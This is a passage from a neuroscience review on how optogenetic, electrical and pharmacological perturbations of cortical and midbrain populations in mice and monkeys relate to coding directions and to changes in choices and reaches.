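The evidence for that conclusion supports a role for non-coding neurons more strongly than it counts against a role for coding ones. The two stimulated groups differed in average selectivity score by only 0.083, compared with about 0.41 between neurons with significant contralateral and ipsilateral preferences, so the experiment tested a weak contrast in selectivity. Gauld and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that few neurons responded strongly to both the whiskers and the laser.

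The regression has a similar weakness. Its coefficients appear to be standardized, since the one for the total number of responding targets (0.31) nearly equals the corresponding correlation. A standardized coefficient depends on how much a count varies as well as on each cell's effect. If the number of coding targets varied little, each coding cell could have had as much effect as a non-coding one without producing a detectable coefficient. The researchers also did not randomize the number of responding cells, which depended on which cells expressed the opsin and how many lay near the laser spots.

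### How the stimulus silences neurons that can affect behavior

Gauld and colleagues attribute the silence of the non-coding neurons to inhibition evoked by whisker movement. They compared trials with the laser alone, whisker movement alone, and both together. In contralateral-coding targets, the response to both together was close to the sum of the separate responses. In ipsilateral-coding and non-coding targets, it was well below the sum, so the laser excited them much less while the whiskers were moving. This shortfall was larger in sessions where whisker movement evoked a stronger response in the surrounding network.

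In this account, whisker input strongly drives a small set of neurons and recruits inhibition that suppresses the rest. A laser pulse can partly overcome this inhibition, and the extra spikes then reach the circuits that make the choice. Gauld and colleagues suggest that the brain might also release the suppressed neurons from inhibition, either during learning or through inhibitory cells that suppress other inhibitory cells, but they did not test either possibility.

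The result shows that a neuron's potential influence on choice can differ from its ordinary contribution. In natural behavior, a neuron contributes its readout weight multiplied by the change in its activity. A non-coding neuron with a large weight does not help tell the two sides apart, because its activity is the same for both, but it affects the choice when a laser makes it fire. A behaviorally inert direction is the reverse case, because activity along it differs between the two sides but perturbing it does not change the choice.

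Such weights are plausible if the mouse compares the total activity of its two hemispheres. Gauld and colleagues propose something close to this, a competition in which any extra spikes on one side help that side win. In their data, total activity would favor the correct side, although a weighted decoder would do better. The two coding groups were about equal in number, but the contralateral-coding neurons responded more strongly to their preferred side (a fluorescence change of 0.18, against 0.12 for the ipsilateral-coding neurons), and contralateral input suppressed the ipsilateral-coding neurons when both sides moved.

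Under this account, the neurons that stimulation suppresses matter too. On average, the laser and whiskers together raised the activity of about 12 untargeted neurons and lowered that of 20. At those averages, total activity would fall if fewer than about eight targets responded. In sessions with few responding targets, choices appeared to lean toward the ipsilateral side, and the bias correlated with the net change in activity (r = 0.23). However, the responses of untargeted neurons did not predict the bias on their own.

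Bounds and Adesnik (2025) reached a similar conclusion in the conference abstract *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on a stimulus detection*. They excited ensembles of neurons in visual cortex (V1) while mice detected visual stimuli. Exciting the neurons most sensitive to the stimulus changed behavior no more than exciting random ensembles. The main predictor of an ensemble's effect on detection was its effect on the activity of the surrounding network. They infer that downstream areas add up V1 activity without favoring the more informative neurons, and they report that the mice's performance fits this suboptimal rule.

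In other work on V1 detection, by contrast, stimulation produced a measurable bias only when the stimulated cells shared tuning for the relevant stimulus. Differences in test conditions may explain part of the disagreement. According to *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (2024), the suppression that stimulation evokes in V1 depends on the strength of the accompanying visual stimulus and on what the neurons encode. Stimulating the same cells can therefore produce different perturbation vectors with faint and strong stimuli. Summing activity across cells is also more useful for detecting a stimulus than for discriminating two gratings, which may raise total activity equally.

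### Separating the stimulus from the decision

Gauld and colleagues could not stimulate choice-coding neurons because they found none. Such neurons are hard to identify in a well-trained animal, which answers correctly on most trials, so the stimulus and the choice vary together. Error trials separate the two, because a neuron that follows the stimulus responds to it in the same way when the animal answers incorrectly, while a neuron that follows the decision changes its response.

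Buetfering, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Behaviorally relevant decision coding in primary somatosensory cortex neurons*, used this logic in layer 2/3 of the mouse's touch cortex during a texture discrimination task. They found two small, distinct populations of neurons intermingled there. "Stimulus neurons" carried information about the texture regardless of what the mouse did, and "decision neurons" carried information about the choice regardless of the texture. The decision neurons' responses became categorical as the mice learned the task, and these neurons carried no conclusive decision signal on trials when the mice failed to respond.

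The recordings alone are compatible with a decision made elsewhere and copied into touch cortex, in which case stimulation would not change behavior. But the mice performed better when Buetfering and colleagues stimulated decision neurons during the task, which suggests that these neurons can influence the choice. In their summary, the researchers do not mention an effect of stimulating stimulus neurons. The results therefore support a causal role for decision neurons but don't establish that they matter more than stimulus neurons.

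Better performance is also a less specific outcome than a bias toward one answer. Exciting neurons that favor the left spout should help when left is correct and hurt when right is correct, so stimulation must suit the trial to improve performance overall. If performance improves without such matching, the animal may have become more attentive. Using ongoing activity to choose when to stimulate can make the test more specific. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* (2025) describes a proof of principle in barrel cortex, in which population activity guided stimulation while mice identified sandpaper as smooth or rough. The aim is to stimulate on trials where activity related to the correct choice is missing and see whether adding it rescues the behavior. Such trials also differ from others in alertness and motivation, so a fair comparison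 would leave a random half of them unstimulated.

### Stimulation that drives the opposite choice

A neuron's preference can also predict the wrong sign for its effect on choice. In 2021, Kayvon Daie, Karel Svoboda and Shaul Druckmann published an experiment on the motor cortex of mice that had to remember their upcoming response. They measured what individual neurons encoded, stimulated groups of fewer than ten, and observed the surrounding network and the response seconds later.

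The stimulation activated a sparse set of connected neurons within roughly 100 µm. Neurons that preferred the same response were more likely to be connected, and different target groups activated different sets of neighbors. Both the targets and their neighbors stayed active for seconds, long after the laser switched off. This matters because motor-planning circuits can restore their activity after a brief disturbance, and a change that faded before the response could not have tested whether the neurons' code predicts their effect on choice.

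The researchers interviewed for Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists identify brain circuit motifs that support short-term memory* (2021) said that stimulating eight neurons in a circuit of about 100,000 was enough to change behavior. To their surprise, stimulating neurons related to one remembered response sometimes produced the opposite response. They could predict when this would happen from how the wider network changed.

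As in Ogando and colleagues' small V1 ensembles, the other cells' response can outweigh the targets' response. Suppose, for example, that left-preferring neurons have entries of 1 in the coding direction and right-preferring neurons have entries of −1. If eight left-preferring targets gain one unit of activity each but recruit 30 right-preferring neurons that gain half a unit each, population activity moves by 8 − 15 = −7 along the coding direction, toward "right".

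Daie and colleagues' result therefore counts more against predictions from single neurons than against population codes. The evoked change in the network still predicted the direction of the behavioral bias, as expected if the readout overlaps the population's coding direction. In barrel cortex, by contrast, neurons with almost no weight in the whisker coding direction affected choices. The two experiments needn't conflict, since a planning circuit that holds one of a few responses in memory may be read out quite differently from a sensory area.

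*Reaching into Space*, a 2026 conference abstract from the University of Geneva, reports another kind of unexpected effect, in motor cortex. Head-fixed mice reached for a water spout to the left, right or center. Neurons in layer 2/3 of the medial anterior cortex formed largely separate ensembles, each tuned to one of the three positions. When the researchers excited fewer than ten neurons tuned to one position, reaches to that position went astray or stopped short, and the mice often failed to touch the water. The researchers detected no change in reaches to the other two positions.

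Exciting the neurons neither helped reaches to their preferred position nor diverted other reaches toward it, as it should have if the neurons simply pulled the paw there. The effect depended on the movement under way, as it did in the striatum, where exciting the push ensemble strengthened pushes without significantly weakening pulls. But exciting the matching ensemble strengthened the action in the striatum and disrupted it here. Possible explanations are that extra spikes at the wrong time spoil a precisely timed movement and that inhibition silences other neurons with the same preference. The abstract doesn't give the number of mice or trials or the effect sizes, and it doesn't mention stimulating untuned neurons, so it supports only a provisional conclusion.

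### Detecting stimulation is not the same as being biased by it

A mouse can respond to stimulation without treating it as evidence about a stimulus. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, trained mice to report activation of barrel cortex itself. Mice earned sugar water by licking after stimulation, and the researchers used catch trials, which had no stimulation, to measure how often the mice licked anyway. Training began with a bright light over the whole area. The researchers then dimmed the light, replaced it with two-photon stimulation of 200 neurons, and varied the number from 5 to 200. They chose neurons that expressed the opsin, regardless of what those neurons encoded.

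The researchers counted only neurons that responded, which was a little under half the number of target zones. In 11 sessions from six mice, the animals began to detect stimulation at about 14 active neurons and approached their best performance at about 37, the points where the fitted curve had covered 10% and 90% of its range. Between these points, each additional neuron raised the probability of a lick by about 5 percentage points. The lower figure varied between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 9 neurons.

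These figures depend on training. The mice detected stimulation of small groups on 17% of trials in the first session and 28% in the second, and they improved about as much when the researchers stimulated different neurons on the second day. The mice had evidently learned a fairly general way to notice extra activity in that part of cortex, instead of learning to recognize particular cells.

An animal can detect stimulation as long as the stimulated state differs from ordinary activity in some way the animal can learn to use. To bias the animal's judgment of a coded variable, the stimulation must have a component of the right sign along the readout for that variable. In the earlier two-neuron example, adding 10 spikes per second to both the rightward and the leftward neuron doesn't change the output of a readout with weights (1, −1), so it wouldn't bias judgments of motion. An animal rewarded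 for noticing the laser could still detect the added spikes with a readout of (1, 1).

The number of neurons needed for detection is not the number needed to change a perceptual choice. In Gauld and colleagues' experiment, about 19 targets responded, close to the 22 that brought Dalgleish and colleagues' mice to the midpoint of their detection curve, yet the average choice between whiskers did not change. Stimulation can also bias choices without reliably triggering licking. The weak bulk flash in Gauld and colleagues' task biased threshold choices by 17 points, but when they presented it without whisker movement, the mice made no response about 94% of the time. The mice may have felt the flash but had little reason to report it, because the researchers did not reward responses to it in that experiment.

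### Choosing control ensembles

These results show why an experiment needs other controls besides a random ensemble. The table gives the predictions for the whisker task if the laser affected only the neurons it targeted. "Contralateral" and "ipsilateral" refer to the side the mouse would report more often.

| What determines the choice | Exciting contralateral-coding cells | Exciting ipsilateral-coding cells | Exciting non-coding cells |
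|---|---|---|---|
| A readout weighted by tuning | Contralateral | Ipsilateral | No shift |
| Total activity in the hemisphere | Contralateral | Contralateral | Contralateral |
| A habit of licking one spout when stimulated | That spout | That spout | That spout |

Stimulating only contralateral-coding cells can't distinguish the first two possibilities. Stimulating opposite-coding cells distinguishes them best, because the two possibilities predict effects of opposite sign. Stimulating non-coding cells tests whether extra activity has an effect even when the cells carry no code. Reversing the rule that links whiskers to spouts distinguishes both possibilities from a licking habit.

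The controls must match the main ensemble in the activity that the laser evokes, not just in the number of targets. In Gauld and colleagues' data, differences in the number of responding cells between two groups of 30 predicted differences in behavior. An experiment that compared tuned and random groups without imaging them could mistake such a difference for an effect of tuning. Measuring the responses before the task isn't enough, because whisker movement reduced the laser's effect on non-coding cells but left its effect on contralateral-coding cells almost unchanged. Two ensembles that respond equally at rest can therefore respond unequally during the stimulus, when the mouse makes its choice. The ensembles should also have a similar spatial arrangement, since stimulation suppressed whisker responses more in neurons close to many active targets.

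Stimulating even a well-matched non-coding ensemble isn't a neutral control if it inhibits coding cells. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues saw performance fall when they excited cells outside the ensemble for the rewarded grating, because activity within that ensemble collapsed. The control stimulation therefore caused a large negative movement along the coding direction. To detect this, experimenters have to compute movement along that direction from the whole recorded population, on control trials as well as the main ones.

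Behavior can distort that measurement, because many neurons respond to the animal's movements. Dalgleish and colleagues found that licking altered the activity of 46% of their neurons. Larger ensembles produced more licks, so a simple average would have included some lick-related activity in the laser's estimated effect. They therefore resampled the trials so that every ensemble size had equal numbers of detected and undetected stimulations. After this correction, stimulating more targets still suppressed more of the surrounding neurons but did not activate more of them.

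They then tested which measure predicted detection in held-out data. The number of active targets explained 66% of the variance, and the activation or suppression of neighboring neurons explained essentially none. Daie and colleagues, by contrast, needed the wider network to predict the sign, but the two studies used different tasks. A mouse that reports any extra activity needs no signed code, so the targets' activity can be enough.

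Comparisons between ensembles also need a direct statistical test of the difference between their effects. If exciting coding cells has a significant effect and exciting non-coding cells does not, the two effects may still not differ significantly from each other. Ideally, experimenters would interleave both kinds of stimulation within a session, as Gauld and colleagues did with their two groups. Their imaging covered about 257 neurons per session in a field 470 µm wide, so changes in deeper layers or other areas could have contributed to the choices without appearing in the measured perturbation vector.

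## Recording a population while it is perturbed

In motor and premotor cortex, unlike in the MT, MSTd and IT experiments, researchers have recorded the surrounding neurons during and after a perturbation. They can then compare where the population state went, and whether it came back, with what the animal did.

### Light that displaced motor cortex without changing reaches

In the December 2022 preprint *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues perturbed the arm region of macaque motor cortex, which includes the primary motor cortex (M1) and the dorsal premotor cortex in front of it. They used light in two monkeys and electric current in two others. Each monkey saw a target in one of four directions, waited up to 0.8 seconds for a go cue and then reached.

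For the light experiments, the researchers expressed an opsin in excitatory neurons and lit one site in M1 and three in premotor cortex. On randomly chosen trials, they delivered a single 200-millisecond pulse before the target appeared, early in the delay, around the go cue or around the start of the movement. They recorded through the light probe and up to three electrodes near it. Between sessions they moved the electrodes but kept lighting the same place, eventually collecting 205 to 246 neurons per site. The population states are therefore averages over trials, assembled from neurons mostly recorded on different days.

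The light changed firing rates strongly up to about 2 mm away. O'Shea and colleagues found that it moved the population state farther than the "task diameter", the largest distance between any two states on normal trials. The part of this shift that lay inside the task subspace, which had 16 to 18 dimensions, was larger than expected for a randomly oriented shift of the same length.

The monkeys' reaches did not change, regardless of when the light came on. The only reported effect on behavior was modestly slower reaction times when the light was delivered to premotor cortex at the go cue, so it disturbed movement preparation to some extent.

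To find out how the light affected task-related activity, O'Shea and colleagues modeled each neuron's firing rate as the sum of a normal pattern that depended on the reach and an extra term that was the same for every reach and every time of stimulation. Letting the normal pattern differ on trials with light did not improve the fit. The light had shifted the population's path through its state space sideways without bending it, so the differences between reaches stayed intact.

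The shift also disappeared soon after the light went off, although normal activity in the same dimensions changes slowly. A linear dynamical model fitted only to normal trials wrongly predicted that the shift would fade slowly.

The activity evoked by the light decayed quickly, which helped distinguish among three accounts of motor cortex. If motor cortex is a reservoir network, able to generate many different patterns, a perturbation in almost any direction should set off long, complicated activity. If the task dynamics occupy only a few dimensions, a perturbation should last only if it reaches those dimensions. If inputs from other areas force the activity along a fixed path, every perturbation should fade quickly. The light experiments were evidence against the reservoir account but could not distinguish between the other two. The low-dimensional account also left unexplained why a perturbation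 that entered the task subspace did not last.

### How a push can grow and then vanish

The explanation that O'Shea and colleagues propose depends on non-normal dynamics. A small invented circuit shows how this works. Suppose a patch of cortex has three groups of neurons. Group T holds the signal for the coming reach. Group E is excitatory and group I is inhibitory. With each value measured as a deviation from baseline, and a prime marking the value one time step later, the activity evolves as

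T′ = 0.95T

E′ = 4(E − I) + T

I′ = 4(E − I)

T keeps 95% of its activity from one step to the next and sends its signal to E, but receives no input from E or I.

A brief flash of light adds 1 to E. At the next step, the difference between E and I is 1, so both groups rise to 4. At the step after that, E and I are equal, so their effects cancel and both return to baseline. T does not change at any step. Adding 1 to T instead has a very different result, as the table shows.

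| Steps after the push | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push on E: activity of E and I | 1, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Push on E: activity of T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push on T: activity of E and I | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 4.95, 4 | 3.3, 2.7 | 2.0, 1.6 |
| Push on T: activity of T | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

In recordings of normal reaches, two reaches that differ by 1 unit in T differ by about 5.5 units in E and 4.4 in I, because T drives E, and E and I amplify what they receive. About 98% of the variance between reaches is therefore in E and I. A procedure that uses variance to find the task subspace would choose a direction almost entirely within E and I. A decoder could read the reach from that direction, but only a push on T has a lasting effect.

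In matrix terms, the slowly fading pattern (5.5, 4.4, 1) is a right eigenvector of the circuit's dynamics. The matching left eigenvector, (0, 0, 1), determines how much of that pattern remains after a push. In a normal matrix these two vectors point the same way. Here the cosine of the angle between them is only 0.14, so the matrix is non-normal. Activation patterns and decoder weights differ in a similar way, but because of shared noise rather than connections between neurons.

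Real cortex is likely to behave this way because of Dale's law, the rule that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Extra activity in the excitatory cells alone then raises the activity of excitatory and inhibitory cells together, which O'Shea and colleagues call the co-activation pattern. In a network of N neurons with connection strengths of about 1/√N, N inputs of the same sign add up to about √N, so the amplification grows with the size of the network. When excitation and inhibition balance, the outputs of the co-activation pattern cancel at the next step.

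To test whether this could explain the recordings, they built linear networks of 1,500 to 2,500 units that obeyed Dale's law and the balance condition. They randomly chose 1% of the dimensions as the task dynamics space and required activity there to evolve without influence from the rest of the network. They fitted the networks only to trials without stimulation. Adding noisy positive input to a random 75% of the excitatory units then produced a displacement like the one in the monkeys. It was large, lay partly inside the task subspace and disappeared soon after the input stopped.

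The task dynamics space is the counterpart of group T. Unlike the task subspace, it does not contain the co-activation pattern, along which normal activity varies a lot but does not persist by itself. Because the task dynamics space has only 1% of the network's dimensions, a random push's projection onto it is about a tenth of the push's length. This fraction shrinks further if the network grows while the number of task dimensions stays fixed.

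The match supports the account less strongly than it may seem. The researchers call it "effectively parameter-free", but they chose the strength of the simulated light to fit the data. To compare a network with the recorded neurons, they also had to learn a set of weights from the stimulated trials, which they tested by leaving out one condition at a time. The low overlap between the light and the task dynamics space was nearly guaranteed because they placed that space at random.

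The model also leaves out the muscles. Non-normal dynamics explain why the displacement did not outlast the light, but the light stayed on for 200 milliseconds, in some trials around the start of the reach. In the three-group circuit, a constant push of 1 on E holds E at 5 and I at 4 for as long as the push lasts. If those groups drove the muscles, the arm would jerk during the pulse. The unchanged reaches therefore also require that the co-activation pattern have little effect on the muscles. This is compatible with O'Shea and colleagues' account, which ties movement to the task dynamics space, but the fast decay alone does not establish it.

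Just before any movement, population activity in motor cortex makes a large jump that is nearly the same whatever the movement. Some researchers have proposed that this jump triggers the movement, but O'Shea and colleagues found that light produced a similar jump without triggering movement. They suggest that much of the natural jump is amplification that accompanies the trigger, which would make it a high-variance signal with little effect of its own.

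### Current that changed reaches by distorting the activity

The other two monkeys received trains of current pulses, most often for 200 milliseconds at 20 to 160 µA, while a Neuropixels probe with 374 recording channels sat 2 to 6 mm from the stimulating electrode. The current creates an artifact that swamps the much smaller voltages of the spikes. The researchers could remove it because it spreads almost evenly along the probe, whereas a spike appears on only a few neighboring channels. In 15 of the 21 sessions, the amplifier still saturated for less than a millisecond at each pulse, so they relied on the gaps of about 2 milliseconds between pulses. They checked that the method recovered the right spikes from simulated stimulation.

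The current slowed reaction times when applied to premotor cortex, as the light did. In some sessions, mostly those in M1, it also visibly bent the path of the hand.

The current shifted the population state in much the same way as the light had. In many sessions it had a further effect. The states for different reaches drew closer together, toward a single point. One can write this contraction as

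x → m + c(x − m) + a

where x is the normal state within the task-related dimensions, m is the point toward which the states converge, c is a number between 0 and 1, and a is a shift that is the same for every reach. Suppose that activity along some dimension is normally 10 for a reach to the left and −10 for a reach to the right. A pure shift of 30 gives 40 and 20, and the two reaches remain 20 apart. A contraction with c = 0.7 toward zero gives 7 and −7, so they are only 14 apart, and any shift leaves that difference as it is.

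O'Shea and colleagues calculated a contraction factor for each session by dividing the variance between conditions on stimulated trials by the same variance on normal trials. A factor of 1 means no contraction, and the factor in the example would be 0.49. The factor stayed near 1 with optical stimulation. With electrical stimulation it was significantly lower on average, and the contraction outlasted the stimulation by hundreds of milliseconds.

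In M1, stronger contraction accompanied larger changes in the monkeys' hand velocity. Across stimulation sessions, the contraction factor explained 63% of the variance in the size of these changes (p = 0.002). The length of the displacement did not predict the change in movement. In premotor cortex, the relationship between contraction and the change in movement was weaker and not significant.

This is good evidence that the size of a perturbation matters less than its relation to the activity that distinguishes one movement from another. It doesn't show that the contraction changed the reaches, because current strength and electrode position differed between sessions, and either could have affected both contraction and movement. Current also excites passing fibers, so it may have reached the arm by routes that the probe didn't record. The comparison between the two tools has a similar weakness,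 since light was used at four sites in two monkeys and current in two other monkeys.

A further analysis helped decide between the two explanations that remained after the experiments with light. The researchers fitted their networks to normal reaches in the monkeys that received current. They estimated the population's position in the task dynamics space from the last 10 milliseconds of stimulation, then used the network to predict the next 200 milliseconds. In most datasets the prediction correlated strongly with the recordings, and it did better than a version with scrambled dynamics but the same time constants. If outside inputs had forced activity along a fixed path, the population should have returned to that path quickly. Instead, it moved from its abnormal starting point as the normal dynamics predicted.

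They suggest a physical reason why current contracts activity. When a pulse starts a spike in the middle of an axon, the spike travels in both directions, and the backward one can collide with a natural spike and cancel it. The current would then replace part of the normal signal instead of adding to it. This fits older findings that stimulation of motor cortex tends to bring the arm to one particular posture wherever it starts.

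O'Shea and colleagues leave open the possibility that light is sometimes effective. Strong light that drives cells close to their maximum rate could also contract activity, and so could silencing, which pulls every state toward zero. Selectively pushing activity into the task dynamics space would test their account more directly, but none of their perturbations targeted particular neural dimensions.

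### Activity that recovers after one-sided silencing

The best evidence that a circuit can correct a perturbation before the animal responds comes from the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a premotor region that maintains a planned lick in mice. In the usual task, a mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits through a delay and then licks left or right to report it.

Jazayeri and Afraz's example of one hemisphere compensating for the other comes from Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*. When silencing of ALM in one hemisphere ended at least 0.3 seconds before the go cue, the mice chose almost as usual. By the go cue, the neurons had regained their selectivity (the difference in their firing between left and right trials), but they had not when both hemispheres were silenced.

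Some dimensions of the population's activity recovered better than others. World Wide's *Relating circuit dynamics to computation*, a seminar abstract on recordings of this kind, describes some dimensions as following their normal course in detail despite the perturbation. The robust dimension carried nearly all the information about behavior that a decoder could find. Because the circuit restored this dimension, anyone who looked only at behavior after one-sided silencing could wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

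Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, examined how the restoration works by recording both hemispheres at once, averaging about 71 neurons in each. They trained a linear decoder in each hemisphere to predict the coming lick from activity during the 1.7-second delay. On single trials the two decoders almost always agreed, and either one predicted what the mouse would do. Small face movements during the delay could have caused some of this agreement, so the researchers estimated the movement-related activity from video and subtracted it. The hemispheres remained considerably correlated.

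Across 79 sessions in 27 mice, average selectivity at the end of the delay was 2.24 spikes per second after brief silencing of one hemisphere, compared with 2.87 on normal trials. The mice chose correctly 77.3% of the time after silencing and 83.9% on normal trials. Recovery of the activity ranged from almost complete in some sessions to almost none in others, and the mice performed better in sessions where it had recovered more.

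The sessions differed in how the two hemispheres influenced each other. Chen and colleagues defined the modularity of a hemisphere as the fraction of its selectivity that survived while the other hemisphere was silenced. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its selectivity when the other was silenced. In others, the left ALM drove the right, so silencing the left abolished selectivity on both sides, while silencing the right hardly affected the left. Activity and behavior recovered well when the unperturbed hemisphere was modular, but neither recovered well when it depended on the silenced one.

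A second copy of the signal is therefore not enough to protect a choice. In the mice with a dominant left hemisphere, a decoder could read the choice from the right ALM on normal trials, but the right ALM could not maintain the choice without the left.

This arrangement depended on training. The standard task presented the pole to the right whiskers, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. In other mice trained with the pole on the left side, the right ALM became the driver. Reversing only the rule linking pole positions to lick directions did not have this effect.

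In the modular mice, the intact hemisphere must not be disrupted by its partner's corrupted activity during silencing, but the silenced hemisphere needs input from the intact one afterward. Chen and colleagues' analysis and models suggest that how strongly the hemispheres influence each other changes with their state of activity, which would allow both. Mice in which this gating was stronger had better short-term memory on trials without perturbation.

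### Perturbations with a lasting effect on choice

Brief one-sided perturbations of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct movements, biased later choices in a similar licking task. In *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex*, Thomas, Yang and colleagues (2023) excited its output neurons with weak light during the whisker stimulus or the delay, and the mice then licked more often toward the opposite side. When the researchers silenced the output neurons by exciting local inhibitory cells, the mice favored the same side as the silenced neurons.

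Both effects began before the response, while the mouse was still feeling the pole or had just finished, and grew stronger when the light came during the delay. They lasted long after the light went off. The light did not significantly change reaction times or licking movements. Strong light caused immediate premature licks, so the researchers used less power in the choice experiments.

The choice activity in ALM shifted persistently in the matching direction, and the choice moved with it. One-sided silencing of ALM usually failed to produce this combination.

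The wiring that Thomas and colleagues describe may explain why the circuit did not correct the change. The colliculus sends signals back to ALM through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Within each half of the colliculus, inhibitory cells that prefer the same side suppress output cells that prefer the opposite side, and the two halves suppress each other. Perturbing one side of the colliculus therefore alters a competition between the two choices. When one side of ALM is silenced, by contrast, the other hemisphere keeps an intact copy of the original choice and can restore the signal.

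The light may not have changed the choice through ALM. The colliculus also projects directly to the part of the brainstem that controls the tongue, so the light could have altered both ALM and the lick without one affecting the other. The bias outlasted the light, so some circuit must have stored it through the delay, and ALM is a natural candidate because its activity shifted. Perturbing the colliculus while preventing the change in ALM could test whether the light's effect on the choice depends on ALM.

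A line attractor is a row of neighboring states in which neural activity can rest. Activity pushed along the row stays where it ends up, while a push away from the row fades. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd et al., 2024) compared these two kinds of push in the hypothalamus, a region that controls aggression and other basic drives. While male mice watched other mice fight, activity in a group of hypothalamic neurons moved along a line attractor.

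Vinograd and colleagues used holographic optogenetics to excite cells that contributed to the line. The effects of successive pulses added up, and the activity persisted after each one. When they excited cells that pushed the activity off the line, it quickly returned. The mice were head-fixed and only watching, so they could not attack, and the experiment does not show whether the persistent activity would have made them more aggressive.

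Theories of working memory in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rely on a similar separation. In these theories, stable dimensions of the population's activity encode the remembered item while other activity changes over time, so a distraction can disturb much of the population without erasing the memory.

### Predicting the effect of a push in advance

If normal activity revealed how a circuit responds to stimulation, researchers could choose stimulation sites from recordings alone. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* reports some success with this approach. The researchers used spontaneous activity in an alert monkey's prefrontal cortex to estimate which electrodes' signals influenced which others. These estimates predicted how current at a single site would change activity across the array. The researchers aim to replace the usual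 trial-and-error search, which is slow and can damage tissue. The method predicts neural activity, not behavior, so it can identify a site that strongly influences the population but not one that would change a choice.

In the light experiment in motor cortex, the linear model that O'Shea and colleagues fitted to normal trials described those trials well but predicted the wrong response to light. This can happen because many different circuits can produce the same natural activity. In the three-group example, E and I always rise and fall with T during normal reaches. A model fitted only to those reaches could predict that activity in E persists by itself, because the data include no cases where E changes while T stays still.

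The linear model reproduced the fast decay when stimulated trials were included in the fit. But it again predicted a slow decay when the entries of the stimulation vector were shuffled among the neurons to imitate a different random pattern of opsin expression. The larger networks predicted the fast decay without training on stimulated trials, because Dale's law and the balance between excitation and inhibition restricted the possible circuits. A prediction from normal activity therefore depends on the model's assumptions about the wiring, and a few real perturbations are needed to check those assumptions.

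### Separating a missed direction from an inert one

Experimenters who record during a perturbation can sort a null result by what happened along the coding direction. The table applies when they measure the population's position along that direction from the start of the perturbation until the animal responds.

| Position along the coding direction | Behavior unchanged | Behavior changed |
|---|---|---|
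| Never moved | The push missed, so the direction remains untested | Another direction or unrecorded neurons caused the change |
| Moved, then returned before the response | The circuit corrected the push | The early displacement mattered, or the push acted by another route |
| Moved and stayed displaced | The direction is inert for this behavior, within the precision of the data | The readout may overlap with the direction |

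Only the experiments in the bottom row test whether behavior at the time of the response depends on the direction. One-sided silencing of ALM in the modular mice belongs in the middle row. The perturbation of the colliculus belongs at the bottom right, although the route through the brainstem remains possible.

The light experiment in motor cortex could go in either of two rows, depending on how one defines the direction. If the direction is the one with the most variance between reaches, the light displaced the population along it during the movement and behavior did not change, so that direction does not seem to affect the path of the hand. If it is a direction in the task dynamics space, the light probably did not displace the population along it. The recordings directly support the first description, but the second depends on the network model, because O'Shea and colleagues inferred the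 task dynamics space from the model and could not observe it in the neurons.

When the state does stay displaced, experimenters can use a null result to calculate an upper bound on the readout's sensitivity to the perturbed direction. Suppose a push leaves the population 6 units toward "left" at the go cue, and the animal's choices on ambiguous trials depend on the population's position along this direction plus random variation with a standard deviation of 4 units. The push should raise left choices from 50% to about 93%. If the experimenters observe 52%, with a standard error of 3 points, the data are compatible with an increase to about 58%, which a push of 0.8 units would produce under the same assumptions. The readout's sensitivity to this direction is therefore at most about an eighth of the assumed value.

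The limit depends on the quality of the recording. O'Shea and colleagues' optogenetic data combine neurons from different days, so they can't show whether the population moved further on some trials than on others, or whether the reach changed on those trials. Chen and colleagues recorded both hemispheres together, but their largest sample from one hemisphere, 159 neurons, is a small part of ALM. A direction estimated from such a sample may omit neurons that carry much of the readout. Their comparison of sessions is also not randomized. They assigned silencing to trials at random, but the mice differed in how well their activity recovered, and a mouse with a more robust circuit may have other advantages in the task.

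## Evidence from silencing and from natural variation

Researchers can also test a decodable signal without choosing a direction to perturb. They can silence the area that carries the signal and see which abilities the animal loses, or they can record activity without intervening and test whether its random fluctuations correlate with the animal's choices. The two methods often give conflicting results for the same area.

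Silencing is a crude perturbation. If it stops a group of neurons from firing, the perturbation vector is −x for those neurons, where x is their normal activity. This removes the part of x that varies with the stimulus, which should make the animal less sensitive to the stimulus. It also removes the constant part, which may bias the animal toward one answer.

### Silencing MT and LIP in the same monkeys

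The parietal area LIP has long been a leading candidate for where the brain adds up evidence for a decision. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested this in two macaques. The monkeys watched a grid of small drifting patterns for about a second, then reported the overall direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters placed the motion where the recorded MT neurons would respond to it. LIP neurons respond before eye movements to a particular place, so the experimenters put one of the targets in that place.

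Choice probability measures how closely a neuron's activity follows the choice across trials with exactly the same stimulus. Given two such trials that ended in different choices, it is how often one could correctly guess from the neuron's firing which trial ended in which choice, so 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. LIP activity also ramped up or down during the motion, faster when the motion was stronger, as expected of a running total of evidence.

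Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but spares passing fibers. In every session, they confirmed with electrodes beside the injection that the neurons had stopped firing, and they estimated that the silenced region was about 2.5 mm in radius. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% across six sessions. Performance returned to normal when the experimenters moved the stimulus outside the affected part of the visual field, so drowsiness could not explain the deficit.

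Silencing LIP did not bias choices, and it reduced sensitivity by a nonsignificant 3.7% across 21 sessions (p = 0.16). Judging from the test statistic, the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 9%, which is small compared with the effect in MT.

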